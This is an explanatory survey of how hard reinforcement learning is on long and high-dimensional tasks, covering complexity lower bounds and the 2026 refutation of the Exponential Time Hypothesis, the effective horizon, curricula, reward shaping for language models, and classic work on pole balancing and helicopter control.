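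In the RL version, the program holds an assignment, sees a clause that the assignment violates, and has to flip one of the clause's three variables. At least one of them must differ from the solution, since the solution satisfies the clause, but nothing indicates which. The episode ends when the program has satisfied nearly all the clauses or when time runs out. If time runs out, the chance of a reward is exponentially small, so a program that has not solved the formula gets no reward unless it plays exponentially many episodes. A program that regularly earns rewards has in effect solved the formula, so any fast RL method for these tasks would be a fast method for 3-SAT. Kane and colleagues use formulas in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of them, so satisfying *nearly* all the clauses is enough to show that the formula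 can be satisfied.

The task also has to meet the condition on features, and this is what weakens the bound. The expected reward under the best policy is a polynomial in the hidden solution, and each term of the polynomial needs a feature of its own. For v variables that takes about 2v⁴ features, or 200 million for a formula with 100 variables. The horizon also grows as v⁴. A cost that is exponential in v is therefore exponential only in the fourth root of d or H, and the theorem states, leaving aside powers of logarithms, that no randomised method can solve all such tasks in time

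exp(min(d^¼, H^¼))

The best known methods take time of about exp(min(d, √H)), where d is the number of features and H is the horizon. If d may grow faster than any power of H, Kane and colleagues can raise the lower bound to nearly exp(√H), close to the running time of these methods.

Unlike the bounds on data, this theorem depends on an unproved assumption, the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps on some formulas with v variables.

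### The refutation of October 2026

That assumption turned out to be false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof refuting the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof.

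The new algorithms solve 3-SAT with n variables in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O(x) means at most a constant times x. The exponent is still close to n, but its ratio to n shrinks toward zero as n grows, whereas the hypothesis required it to stay above some fixed fraction of n. The algorithms use no random choices. Since a randomised algorithm is free to ignore its random choices, the randomised version of the hypothesis fell at the same time.

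For RL, the damage is limited to bounds on computation that relied on the hypothesis:

| Result | What it limits | Unproved assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues | Queries to a simulator | None | Stands |
| Wang and colleagues | Interactions, despite a clear best action | None | Stands |
| The 2022 result | Computation, which cannot be polynomial | NP ≠ RP | Stands if NP ≠ RP |
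| Kane and colleagues | Computation, which must be exponential | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Has lost its support |

The bounds on queries and interactions would hold even if P = NP, because no amount of computing power can give a program information it has not yet observed.

The fourth result may still be true even though it has lost its support. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the failure of the hypothesis does not refute the statements derived from it. He also points out that the new algorithm does not help with other well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For RL, the new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than the square root of a logarithm, and Kane and colleagues' bound already leaves out powers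 of logarithms.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that may serve as a replacement. In its modern form, it holds that for any power c below 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). The new algorithms are consistent with it. The paper proves that many bounds that relied on the old hypothesis still hold under this one with a slightly smaller exponent, and that the argument extends to randomised algorithms. It does not discuss RL, but its result depends mainly on how much a problem grows when translated from 3-SAT, and in Kane and colleagues' proof the number of features grows as v⁴. If the result carries over, their bound would keep nearly the same form, with the power ¼ replaced by any number below ¼.

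The refutation also doesn't give anyone a faster way to train an RL system. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Improved versions lower the threshold, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type give no speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

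### Why ordinary tasks can be easier

Every lower bound above is for a task that a mathematician designed to be hard. RL programs that start with random actions have nonetheless learned many games whose episodes are far too long for learning to be feasible in the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues investigated what makes those games easier.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" collected 155 tasks from popular RL benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. All are deterministic, with 3 to 18 actions and horizons of 10 to 200 steps. For each task, a program listed every state, up to tens of millions, and the result of every action. The researchers could then calculate the bounds from earlier theorems exactly and compare them with the number of interactions real RL methods needed. The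 bounds predicted success and failure poorly.

A different property better predicted which tasks PPO, a widely used RL method, would solve. An action can be scored by taking it, acting at random until the episode ends, and averaging the total reward over many attempts. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always choosing the action with the highest score is the best possible policy. PPO found an optimal policy within five million interactions in 80 of those 104 tasks (77%), but in only 15 of the 51 tasks without the property (29%). The correlation between having the property and being solved is about 0.46, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

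Random play can be informative because many tasks reward partly good behaviour. In pole balancing, a push that moves the cart under the leaning pole tends to delay the fall even if every later push is random, so that push has a higher average score. With a combination lock, one correct digit followed by random ones almost always earns nothing, so nearly all the scores are zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a simple algorithm. From its current state, the program tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random attempts to finish the episode, and averages the results. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. This uses Aᵏ × m attempts per decision. Since m can also be written as a power of A, the two factors combine into Aᴱ, where

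E = k + log_A m

is the *effective horizon*. An episode has H decisions, and each attempt takes at most about H steps, so the total is around H² × Aᴱ interactions. The cost is exponential in E, and H contributes only a square.

Suppose a program learns a task with four actions and a horizon of 100 steps, using one step of lookahead and 64 random attempts per action. Since 64 = 4³, the effective horizon is 1 + 3 = 4, and the whole task takes about 100² × 4⁴ = 2.56 million interactions. The worst case for the same number of actions and steps is on the order of 4¹⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, interactions. In the combination lock, random attempts are useless and the program has to look ahead almost to the end, so the effective horizon E is close to the full horizon H, and the number of interactions again grows exponentially with H.

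In most of the 155 tasks, the effective horizon was much shorter than the real one. On four measures, including correlation and accuracy, bounds based on it matched the number of interactions measured for PPO and for DQN, another standard method, better than several earlier bounds did. The simple algorithm needed fewer interactions than DQN in more than half of the tasks. The effective horizon also predicted the effect of adding rewards for partial progress, and of starting from a policy trained on human play or on a similar task instead of from random actions. None of these earlier bounds depends on both the rewards and the starting policy, so none could account for both effects.

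This study provides only limited evidence about harder tasks. Its tasks are deterministic, so a program can succeed by memorising one good sequence of actions. The study therefore leaves out generalisation, which is where the bounds of Weisz and colleagues apply. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks on which existing methods can make some progress, which may favour tasks with short effective horizons. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also required a complete list of states, which nobody can produce for most tasks outside such a collection.

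Even where the theory fits, the number of interactions needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon. With 18 actions, each extra step multiplies that number by 18. Whether harder tasks need exponentially more interactions therefore depends on whether they have longer effective horizons. The 155 tasks differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot establish how the effective horizon changes as a single task grows.

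## Long tasks that are rewarded only at the end

The most direct way to make a task harder is to add steps. Suppose a task has H steps, all of which must go right, and the system gets each one right with probability q. An attempt then succeeds with probability qᴴ. If the only reward comes at the end, the system needs 1/qᴴ attempts on average to earn its first reward. Each added step multiplies that number by 1/q, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps.

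| Steps | Success at q = 0.9 | Attempts per success | Success at q = 0.99 | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 1.4 billion | 13% | 7.5 |

By the same formula, the longest task that a system completes half the time grows from about 7 steps at q = 0.9 to 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that this growth becomes steep once accuracy per step passes about 80%. A model whose scores on short questions have nearly stopped rising may therefore still be improving quickly on long tasks.

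Small gains matter just as much during training. At 200 steps, raising q from 0.90 to 0.92 cuts the expected number of attempts per success from 1.4 billion to about 17 million. Most of the attempts therefore come at the start, before the system has received more than a few rewards, and raising q by other means avoids most of them.

### The combination lock

How hard it is to reach the first success depends on what the system can learn from failure. The combination lock behind Laidlaw and colleagues' worst-case theorem is the extreme case. A failed guess rules out one combination and gives no information about the others, so q cannot rise before the first success. With ten digits on each dial, a ten-dial lock takes 10 billion random guesses on average.

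Small changes to the lock remove the exponential growth. If each dial clicks at the right digit, which is a dense reward, opening the ten-dial lock takes at most 100 tries, ten per dial. Practice on shorter locks also works if their combinations are the first digits of the long one. A person finds the first digit on a one-dial lock, keeps it, and looks for the second on a two-dial lock. This is a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks ordered from easy to hard. Practice on the short locks would not help if every lock had its own random combination.

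Counting the possible sequences of messages in a long task greatly overstates how much a language model has to search to find a right one. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that if a model could write A different messages in each turn, a task of T turns has Aᵀ possible sequences. But it also notes that many messages differ only in wording, such as two ways of asking who the US president is. A long task may therefore have a vast number of right sequences. A trained language model's guesses are also much better than random from the start.

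### When errors are not independent

The formula qᴴ assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever came before. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with chains of grade-school arithmetic problems, in which each answer supplies a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet determines the length of a letter.

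Their model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. The arithmetic may also have been harder, because computed answers replace the round numbers a textbook would use. The decline from two problems to five still looks roughly exponential, with each added problem multiplying accuracy by 0.47 on average. A forecast based on single problems would have correctly predicted a roughly exponential decline, but with far too high a q.

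Errors can also lower the success rate less than the formula predicts, because many tasks let the agent correct them. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes has an effective q of 0.99. That raises its success rate on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%.

Current models still score lower as tasks get longer, but the size of the drop varies widely. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that build working 3D worlds. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a tool for running and revising code. Such tools do not always help this much, since the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also fell to about a fifth when it used a similar tool, Claude Code. These scores measure quality, not success rates, so they can't be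 used to calculate q.

### Why a batch of attempts can teach nothing

The attempts before the first reward are only part of the training required, because the system also has to learn from the rewards it gets. GRPO, a common RL method for language models, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If they all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

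Even a group with both successes and failures gives a noisy signal, because training discourages a good decision early in a long attempt if a later mistake spoils the result. Jiang and colleagues explain that this noise can grow exponentially with the horizon. In their experiments, GRPO became unstable as the number of turns rose, while PPO stayed stable but learned more slowly. PPO trains a second network to evaluate intermediate states, much as Anderson's pole balancer did.

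Motwani and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let qⱼ be the chance of getting step j right when all earlier steps were right. The chance of completing the task is

s = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_H

For long tasks, an update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts in the batch. To keep the ratio constant as s shrinks, N must grow as 1/s. If every qⱼ starts between two fixed limits, one above 0 and one below 1, then s shrinks like αᴴ for some α below 1, so N must grow like 1/αᴴ.

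Even if the batch were large enough to remove all noise, the improvement from one update would shrink like α²ᴴ, because a small change to one step barely affects the chance of completing all of them. With α = 0.5, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the required batch size by about 1,000 and divides the improvement per update by about a million.

### Training on shorter tasks first

The theorem also covers a curriculum that trains on one-step tasks, then two-step tasks, and so on, adding a step only when the newest one is reliable enough. For example, a 50% success rate on a 50-step task requires each step to succeed about 98.6% of the time. With that goal, when the system starts on step 30, it already gets through the first 29 steps in about two-thirds of its attempts, and each of those attempts provides information about the new step.

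The batch now has to grow only in proportion to H. It has to be large enough to contain some failures at the new step, which fall to about one in 70 near the end of a stage. The improvement per update no longer depends on H, and the total number of attempts over all H stages is polynomial in H.

This result depends on several assumptions. Every step must have a reasonable chance of success from the start, so no step can require a skill the system entirely lacks. A checker must be available for tasks of every length. The system must not forget earlier steps while it learns later ones, and the size of the improvement per update must not collapse as a step nears its target. The proof also gives each step its own parameters, so practice at step 5 cannot directly improve the skill specific to step 6. Real networks share parameters across steps, which could make direct training on long tasks easier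 than the theorem implies, or make forgetting more likely.

Motwani and colleagues then trained their model on the arithmetic chains with outcome rewards only. They compared a curriculum from one problem to five with three alternatives that used equal computation:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
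| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five problems. On chains of eight, longer than any in training, accuracy rose from zero to 2.2%. Training only on single problems barely improved accuracy on the longer chains, which supports the view that these need skills of their own.

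The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem itself. Five lengths are too few to distinguish exponential growth from a steep power law. According to the theory, training on a random mixture of lengths should be only about H times slower than a curriculum, yet in the experiment it left the model much worse than before training. Direct training on chains of five also had some successes to learn from. The model attempted each chain 16 times, and at a success rate of 3.6%, about 44% of these groups of attempts would contain at least one success if all chains were equally hard. Something besides missing rewards must have contributed to these failures.

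Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found similar benefits on other tasks. One is Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle needs little more than arithmetic with two numbers, but with six it also requires estimating and backtracking. Models trained from easy to hard learned to solve puzzles they had failed at first. Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum with suitably chosen stages needs fewer samples in total than direct training. They found that the easy tasks must be phased out of training, because a model that practises them for too long learns shortcuts that fail on harder ones.

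Problems without difficulty labels were ranked by the model's own error rate over 20 attempts. This method cannot rank problems that the model always fails, because they all have the same error rate.

A curriculum can also limit the length of attempts without changing the task. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) adjusted the limit on an agent's turns during training, keeping it slightly above the length of most of the agent's recent successful attempts. They cite earlier work in which a generous limit from the start led agents to take unproductive actions, after which training collapsed. In their tests, success rose with the limit and then levelled off, and adjusting the limit reduced the tokens used per training step by up to 25%.

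### Rewarding progress along a known solution

When a task has no shorter versions, a developer may still be able to reward part of a long attempt. But simple ways of doing this can reward failure more than success. If a model earns a point for each intermediate result in a textbook solution, an attempt that gets nine out of ten and then fails may score higher than one that reaches the answer by a different route.

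*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that avoids this. A language model breaks one reference solution into a list of intermediate results, or *points*, ending with the answer, and records the dependencies between them. The training procedure cuts each attempt into segments, usually four. After each segment, a judge model counts the points reached so far, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. If the counts are 2, 5, 5 and 6, the rewards are 2, 3, 0 and 1. The model being trained thus gets credit for the productive parts of an attempt that never reaches the answer.

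Fu and colleagues guard against backfiring with a rule they call shortcutting. A point counts as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, and a correct final answer makes every point count. An attempt therefore earns the full total if and only if it solves the problem, whatever route it takes. They use this to prove that the point reward is unbiased, in the sense that it has exactly the same best policies as the outcome reward if some policy always solves the problem.

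The guarantee covers only the best policies. One policy might solve a problem 30% of the time and otherwise reach no points, while another always reaches 90% of the points but never the answer. The first gets a higher average outcome reward, but the second gets a higher average point reward. If the model is too weak to solve the problem reliably, training on the point reward could therefore move it toward policies that solve the problem less often.

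Fu and colleagues calculate that, for a task with n points, each reached with probability p once its prerequisites are in place, the number of attempts needed for a given precision with outcome rewards grows like 1/pⁿ. This agrees with Motwani and colleagues' theorem. With segment rewards, the signal from each attempt stays about constant when every point depends on the one before, because the early segments provide information even if the later ones fail. When the points are independent, the signal gets stronger as n grows.

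They tested this on synthetic word problems that require a chosen number of operations, using a small Qwen3 model and 400 million training tokens for each method. The table gives success rates:

| Operations | Before training | Outcome reward | Points, scored per attempt | Points, scored per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 5.6% | 8.4% | 33.4% | 41.5% |
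| 24 | 5.6% | 9.1% | 8.9% | 19.1% |

On short problems, outcome rewards worked as well as segment rewards. On problems with 16 operations, outcome rewards barely worked, while segment rewards raised the success rate about sevenfold. The kind of partial credit also mattered. When a judge rewarded each segment for being logically sound, whether or not it led towards the answer, the model's success rate at 16 operations was only 7.5%.

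Their hardest test used competition-style mathematics problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training with outcome rewards, the model's success rate on a single attempt was 0.4%, the same as before. With segment rewards it was 3.5%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose from 2.3% to 14.8%. The gain in single-attempt success disappeared when the model had to reach the points in the same order as the reference solution.

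These problems were not completely out of reach. Fu and colleagues kept only those that the model had solved at least once when shown the opening paragraphs of a solution written by a more powerful model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method had little advantage on less extreme problems. After training on a broader set, the model solved 53.5% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 56.0% with outcome rewards.

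### Outcome rewards with a good enough start

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that long tasks often need neither partial credit nor a curriculum. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs code to do everyday jobs across nine simulated apps. Attempts averaged more than 40 turns, and each earned a reward of 1 if it passed every hidden test at the end and 0 otherwise.

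Training used only 90 tasks. In each of 90 updates the model attempted every task 32 times, for a total of 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 hours of GPU time. The trained model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks and 67.6% of a harder set that includes apps absent from training. It ranked first on the public leaderboard in February 2026, although systems built around larger models have since scored higher.

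If each of 40 turns had a 90% chance of going right and success required all of them to go right, this run would have started with a success rate of about 1.5%. The untrained model completed 22.8% of the standard test tasks under the same limits on turns and tokens, and 32.4% under more generous ones. A rate of 22.8% over 40 turns corresponds to a q of about 0.96. The agent also sees error messages and can fix its code, so an attempt can still succeed after a wrong turn.

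Pu and colleagues calculate how often a group of attempts teaches the model anything. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a hard task with p = 0.05, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Earlier researchers had used small groups of attempts and found that the hardest tasks harmed training, but with groups of 32, leaving those tasks out lowered the final score by 6 points. Groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates.

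The same formula shows why this result is compatible with the theorem. When p is small, the group size needed for a given chance of a mixed group is proportional to 1/p. For example, a group that needs about 32 attempts at 5% needs 320 at 0.5% and 3,200 at 0.05%. If p falls as qᴴ, the group size has to grow exponentially with H. Using larger groups does not avoid this growth, but the number of attempts needed on AppWorld was manageable. If the starting success rate had been one in a million, all 259,200 attempts together would have produced about 0.26 successes on average.

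Pu and colleagues' variations on the training run also suggest caution about blaming failures on task length. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave 77.7%, against 79.5% for the outcome reward under the same conditions, so partial credit did not help. Cutting the group size to 8 lowered the score to 63.1%, though this also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. Splitting each batch into two successive updates lowered the score to 62.1%. Similar runs had stalled near 47% before the team fixed faults in the software that ran the simulated apps. The team trained each variant only once, but differences this large mean that an unsuccessful run on a long task is poor evidence of an exponential barrier.

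The approach also worked for repairing real software, where it raised the share of problems that a nine-billion-parameter model resolved from 31.3% to 47.9%. Here too, the model started with a substantial success rate, and a program could check every result.

### What each remedy requires

A curriculum needs shorter tasks that exercise the skills of the longer ones, with enough intermediate levels that a system that has mastered one level sometimes succeeds at the next. Arithmetic chains have these levels built in. Programming also suits a curriculum well, since jobs range from fixing a line to building an application, and tests can check many of them. A problem that depends on a single unfamiliar idea is much less suited to a curriculum, because practice on easier problems may not bring the system any closer to solving it.

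Training can work with fairly few long tasks, which is useful because they are expensive to create. Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains in one curriculum and added more single problems. Accuracy at every length stayed about the same or improved slightly, but training used 24% more tokens.

Progressive point matching requires a reference solution, so it only works on tasks that someone or something can already solve. Experts can write the solutions for work that people know how to do, and their effort should grow roughly in proportion to the length of the task, not exponentially. The method also requires a judge that can recognise the same intermediate result in a different form, which is easier in mathematics than in work such as running a company.

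A policy that succeeds with probability p needs about 1/p attempts per success, so training on outcome rewards alone is practical only if the starting policy succeeds often enough. For a language model, that policy comes largely from its earlier training on text. How low p can be depends on the resources each attempt takes. Thousands of attempts are practical for a short mathematics problem, but not for a job that occupies an agent and its computers for a week.

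A developer can combine these remedies so that each has to achieve less. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right. It would succeed on a 200-step task about once in 1.4 billion attempts, but on a 10-step task about one time in three, so it can start practising there. If that practice raises its per-step accuracy to 99% on long tasks as well, it will succeed on 13% of 200-step tasks, which is often enough for outcome rewards to improve it further. The arithmetic chains show that gains on short tasks do not automatically carry over to long ones, so the developer would probably also need tasks of intermediate length.

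The pessimists' first premise is therefore strongest for long tasks that have no useful easier versions, no known solution and almost no chance of success at the start. An unsolved research problem would closely resemble the combination lock if it depended on several new ideas and gave no sign of progress until all of them were in place.

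## From balancing a pole to hovering a helicopter

Balancing a pole takes thousands of good decisions in a row, but the task has little in common with the combination lock. A slightly wrong push makes the pole lean slightly more, similar states call for similar pushes, and a bad policy fails within a second or so. The helicopter task is larger mainly in its state dimension, which rises from 4 to 12 and exceeds 50 for a walking robot. If the amount of training RL needs grew exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for a program that fills in a table, we should see it in these tasks.

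### Learning from a few dozen falls

In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart. It used a table of states like the one behind the curse of dimensionality, but divided each variable into only a few intervals. Each cell, or box, held an instruction to push left or right, initially chosen at random. Politis and Licata (1983) explain the learning rule in *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*. For each box the system entered, the program recorded the time from entry until the pole fell. After the first attempt, it reversed the instruction in every box it had visited. From then on, it kept whichever instruction had led to longer survival. Rosen, Goodwin and Vidal report in *Learning by State Recurrence Detection* that after 600 attempts, BOXES could keep the pole up for 72,000 steps.

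BOXES learned only when the pole fell, so its learning slowed as it got better. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) kept the boxes but added a critic, a failure predictor like the one in Anderson's later program, so that the system could learn from every push. With the critic, the program balanced the pole for more than 60,000 steps within its first 100 attempts.

Rosen and colleagues ran this program again with and without the critic, ten times each. By the 100th attempt, it lasted an average of 1,578 steps without the critic and 131,297 with it. They then tried a different addition, a reward for returning to a box after leaving it, because a system that keeps returning to the same states has not fallen over. The version that gave larger rewards for quicker returns lasted more than 400,000 steps, close to the 500,000-step limit for each attempt. The task, the boxes and the number of attempts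 stayed the same, so the change in learning rule alone accounted for the difference of about 250-fold.

In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto used the 1983 program with 162 boxes and counted the task as learned once the pole stayed up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. A typical run took about 70 failures. Politis and Licata found an error in the original program, and once they corrected it, a quarter-metre pole reached its limit within a single time step. Their own version used a ten-metre pole, which fell much more slowly, and in one example run it passed the 10,000-step mark on its 28th attempt.

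These numbers are low largely because of the boxes. People had chosen the intervals, which determined what states the program could tell apart. Anderson's network had to discover useful distinctions by itself, and it failed about 8,000 times, over a hundred times as often. Anderson had also deliberately made the task harder by shifting the state variables away from zero, so that what the network learned about a pole leaning right would not automatically carry over to a pole leaning left. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Anderson started each attempt from a random position and counted every failure in runs of 500,000 steps. Still, a sensible division of the state space probably prevented thousands of failures.

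The amount of training needed can also rise while the dimension stays the same. When Selfridge and colleagues shortened the track from 4.8 metres to 2, the program needed more than 250 failures to learn the task from scratch. A curriculum that shortened the track in stages, from 4.8 metres to 4, 3 and then 2, removed most of the increase, taking 82 failures in total. A curriculum didn't help with a pole ten times as heavy, which took 86 failures from scratch and 88 when the program learned with the light pole first.

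The 1983 pole was simulated. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, applied the same controller to a real pendulum. As far as they knew, no one had done this with RL before.

### PILCO and the value of knowing what the model doesn't know

Thousands of falls do little harm in simulation, but they would wear out a cheap robot. Deisenroth and Rasmussen's (2011) model-based method, PILCO, avoids many of them by improving its policy inside a learned model. It starts with random pushes and fits the model to the results. It then improves the policy inside the model, tries the new policy once on the real system, refits the model with the new data included, and repeats.

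Planning with a model fitted to a few seconds of data is risky. Suppose the data show the pole only hanging down and swinging a little. Many models fit these data equally well but make different predictions about what happens near the top. If the program treats one of them as correct, it may find a policy that works well in the model but fails on the real cart.

PILCO uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of error, narrow near recorded data and wide elsewhere. The program carries these margins forward from step to step, so a plan that passes through unfamiliar states ends in a wide spread of possible outcomes. It scores a policy by averaging over that spread, so a single optimistic guess about unfamiliar states isn't enough to give the policy a good score. When Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the predictions but removed the margins, the program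 failed to learn a simulated version of the task.

The model also makes the policy easier to improve. PILCO's predictions are formulas, so the program can calculate how a small change to each of the policy's parameters would affect the score. A model-free method has to estimate this from noisy trials, and the noise grows quickly with the number of parameters.

The cart-and-pole task in these experiments was harder than Anderson's, because the pole started hanging down and the cart had to swing it up before balancing it. PILCO learned to do this on a real cart from 17.5 seconds of experience. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes a simulated version in which the controller could change its push every tenth of a second. At that rate, 17.5 seconds is 175 interactions. Earlier methods that learned the cart and pole without prior knowledge needed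 at least ten times as much experience, and two of them only balanced a pole that was already upright.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen then applied the method to two larger simulated systems, a double pendulum and a unicycle. The double pendulum has a second pole hinged to the end of the first, and the unicycle stays upright by driving its wheel and spinning a heavy disc.

| Task | State variables | Attempts | Experience | Policy parameters |
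|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole | 4 | Up to 10 | 17.5 s | 305 |
| Swing up and balance a double pendulum | 6 | 20–30 | 60–90 s | 1,816 |
| Keep a unicycle upright | 12 | About 20 | 20–30 s | 28 |

Going from one pole to two adds two variables and multiplies the experience needed by 3.4 to 5.1. If that growth were exponential, a task with 12 variables, such as the unicycle, would take between 40 minutes and 3.4 hours of experience. A power law through the same two points gives 8 to 25 minutes, but the unicycle took about half a minute.

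That result doesn't refute either curve, because the unicycle task differed in much more than its dimension. The unicycle started roughly upright and only had to stay there, so a linear policy with 28 parameters was enough. Neither swing-up task can be solved with a linear policy. The experimenters also ended each attempt when the unicycle fell, which happened almost immediately early in training, so about 20 attempts added up to only 30 seconds. Deisenroth and Rasmussen caution that PILCO's efficiency in high dimensions depends on how complex the dynamics and the policy are.

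Tasks with the same number of state variables can require very different amounts of experience. In an earlier note, *Bayesian Inference for Efficient Learning in Control*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2009) also applied their method to the Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the first joint. Its state has four variables (two angles and two velocities), just like the cart and pole, but the solution they illustrate took about 75 seconds of experience, over four times as much as the cart and pole. That difference is as large as the one between the single and the double pendulum.

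PILCO saves data by doing more computation. *Model-based Path Integral Stochastic Control* (2014) compared four methods on the cart and pole and found that PILCO needed little data but took the longest to finish. It is slow partly because a standard Gaussian process works with a table that has a row and a column for every recorded interaction. The table has about 31,000 entries for 175 interactions, but it would have 32 billion for an hour of data at 50 interactions a second.

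PILCO also depends on a reward that shows which changes to the policy help. In these tasks, the penalty shrank smoothly as the system got closer to its target. If only the exact target counts and none of the predicted outcomes comes near it, small changes to the policy don't affect the score, and learning stops. PILCO did learn the cart and pole task with an extremely narrow target, but its inventors don't guarantee that this will work in general.

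### Eight minutes of flight

PILCO had no built-in knowledge of physics. Eight years earlier, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003) had built a great deal of physics into a controller for the Yamaha R-50, an unmanned helicopter 3.6 metres long. Even hovering is complicated because the tail rotor, which stops the body from spinning, also pushes the helicopter sideways, so it has to lean slightly the other way to stay in place. Fifty times a second, the onboard computer estimated the 12 state variables and the policy set four controls.

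A human pilot first flew the helicopter, and the team used 339 seconds of this flight to fit a model and another 140 seconds to test it. At 50 readings a second, the data used to fit the model came to about 17,000 interactions. Anderson's runs with the pole, which has a third as many state variables, lasted 500,000 interactions.

To predict the next state, the model fits a linear formula to the recorded moments most like the present one, giving the closest moments the most weight. It then adds random noise to represent what the formula misses. A prediction can be good one step ahead and useless a second later, so Ng and colleagues also compared longer simulated flights with the test data to check that the real helicopter rarely strayed outside the model's margins of error. They were careful because someone else's learned controller had flown this helicopter successfully in simulation and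 then failed on the real machine.

All the trial and error took place in the model. Because of the noise, the same policy scored differently each time, and a worse policy could beat a better one by luck. With ordinary random simulations, the search found no reasonable controller. The team's method, PEGASUS, draws all the random numbers in advance and uses the same ones for every policy. A policy's score then stays the same each time it is tested, and the program can improve the policy by making small changes and keeping those that raise its score.

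To score one version of the policy, the program simulated 30 flights of 35 seconds each, or 1,050 seconds of flying. That is about three times the length of the flight data used to build the model. A search compares many versions, so it must have used far more simulated experience than real experience. The team split the work among several computers.

On its first real flight, the learned policy kept the helicopter stable. Ng and colleagues' plots of position and velocity show that it hovered more steadily than a pilot whom Yamaha had trained and licensed to fly this type of helicopter. After further training in simulation, the policy also flew three manoeuvres from the most difficult class of a model-helicopter competition, including a triangle flown mostly backwards with turns on the spot.

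The small amount of flight data was enough partly because people had supplied so much else:

- The pilot provided examples of controlled flight, so the program never had to learn how to stay in the air by crashing an expensive machine.
- A helicopter facing east behaves like one facing north. The team therefore described its motion relative to its own body, which removed four of the 12 variables from the model.
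- They wrote known physics into the model. The next position follows from the current position and velocity, for example, and rolling to one side has no direct effect on forward speed. They also added three hidden variables for delays in the controls.
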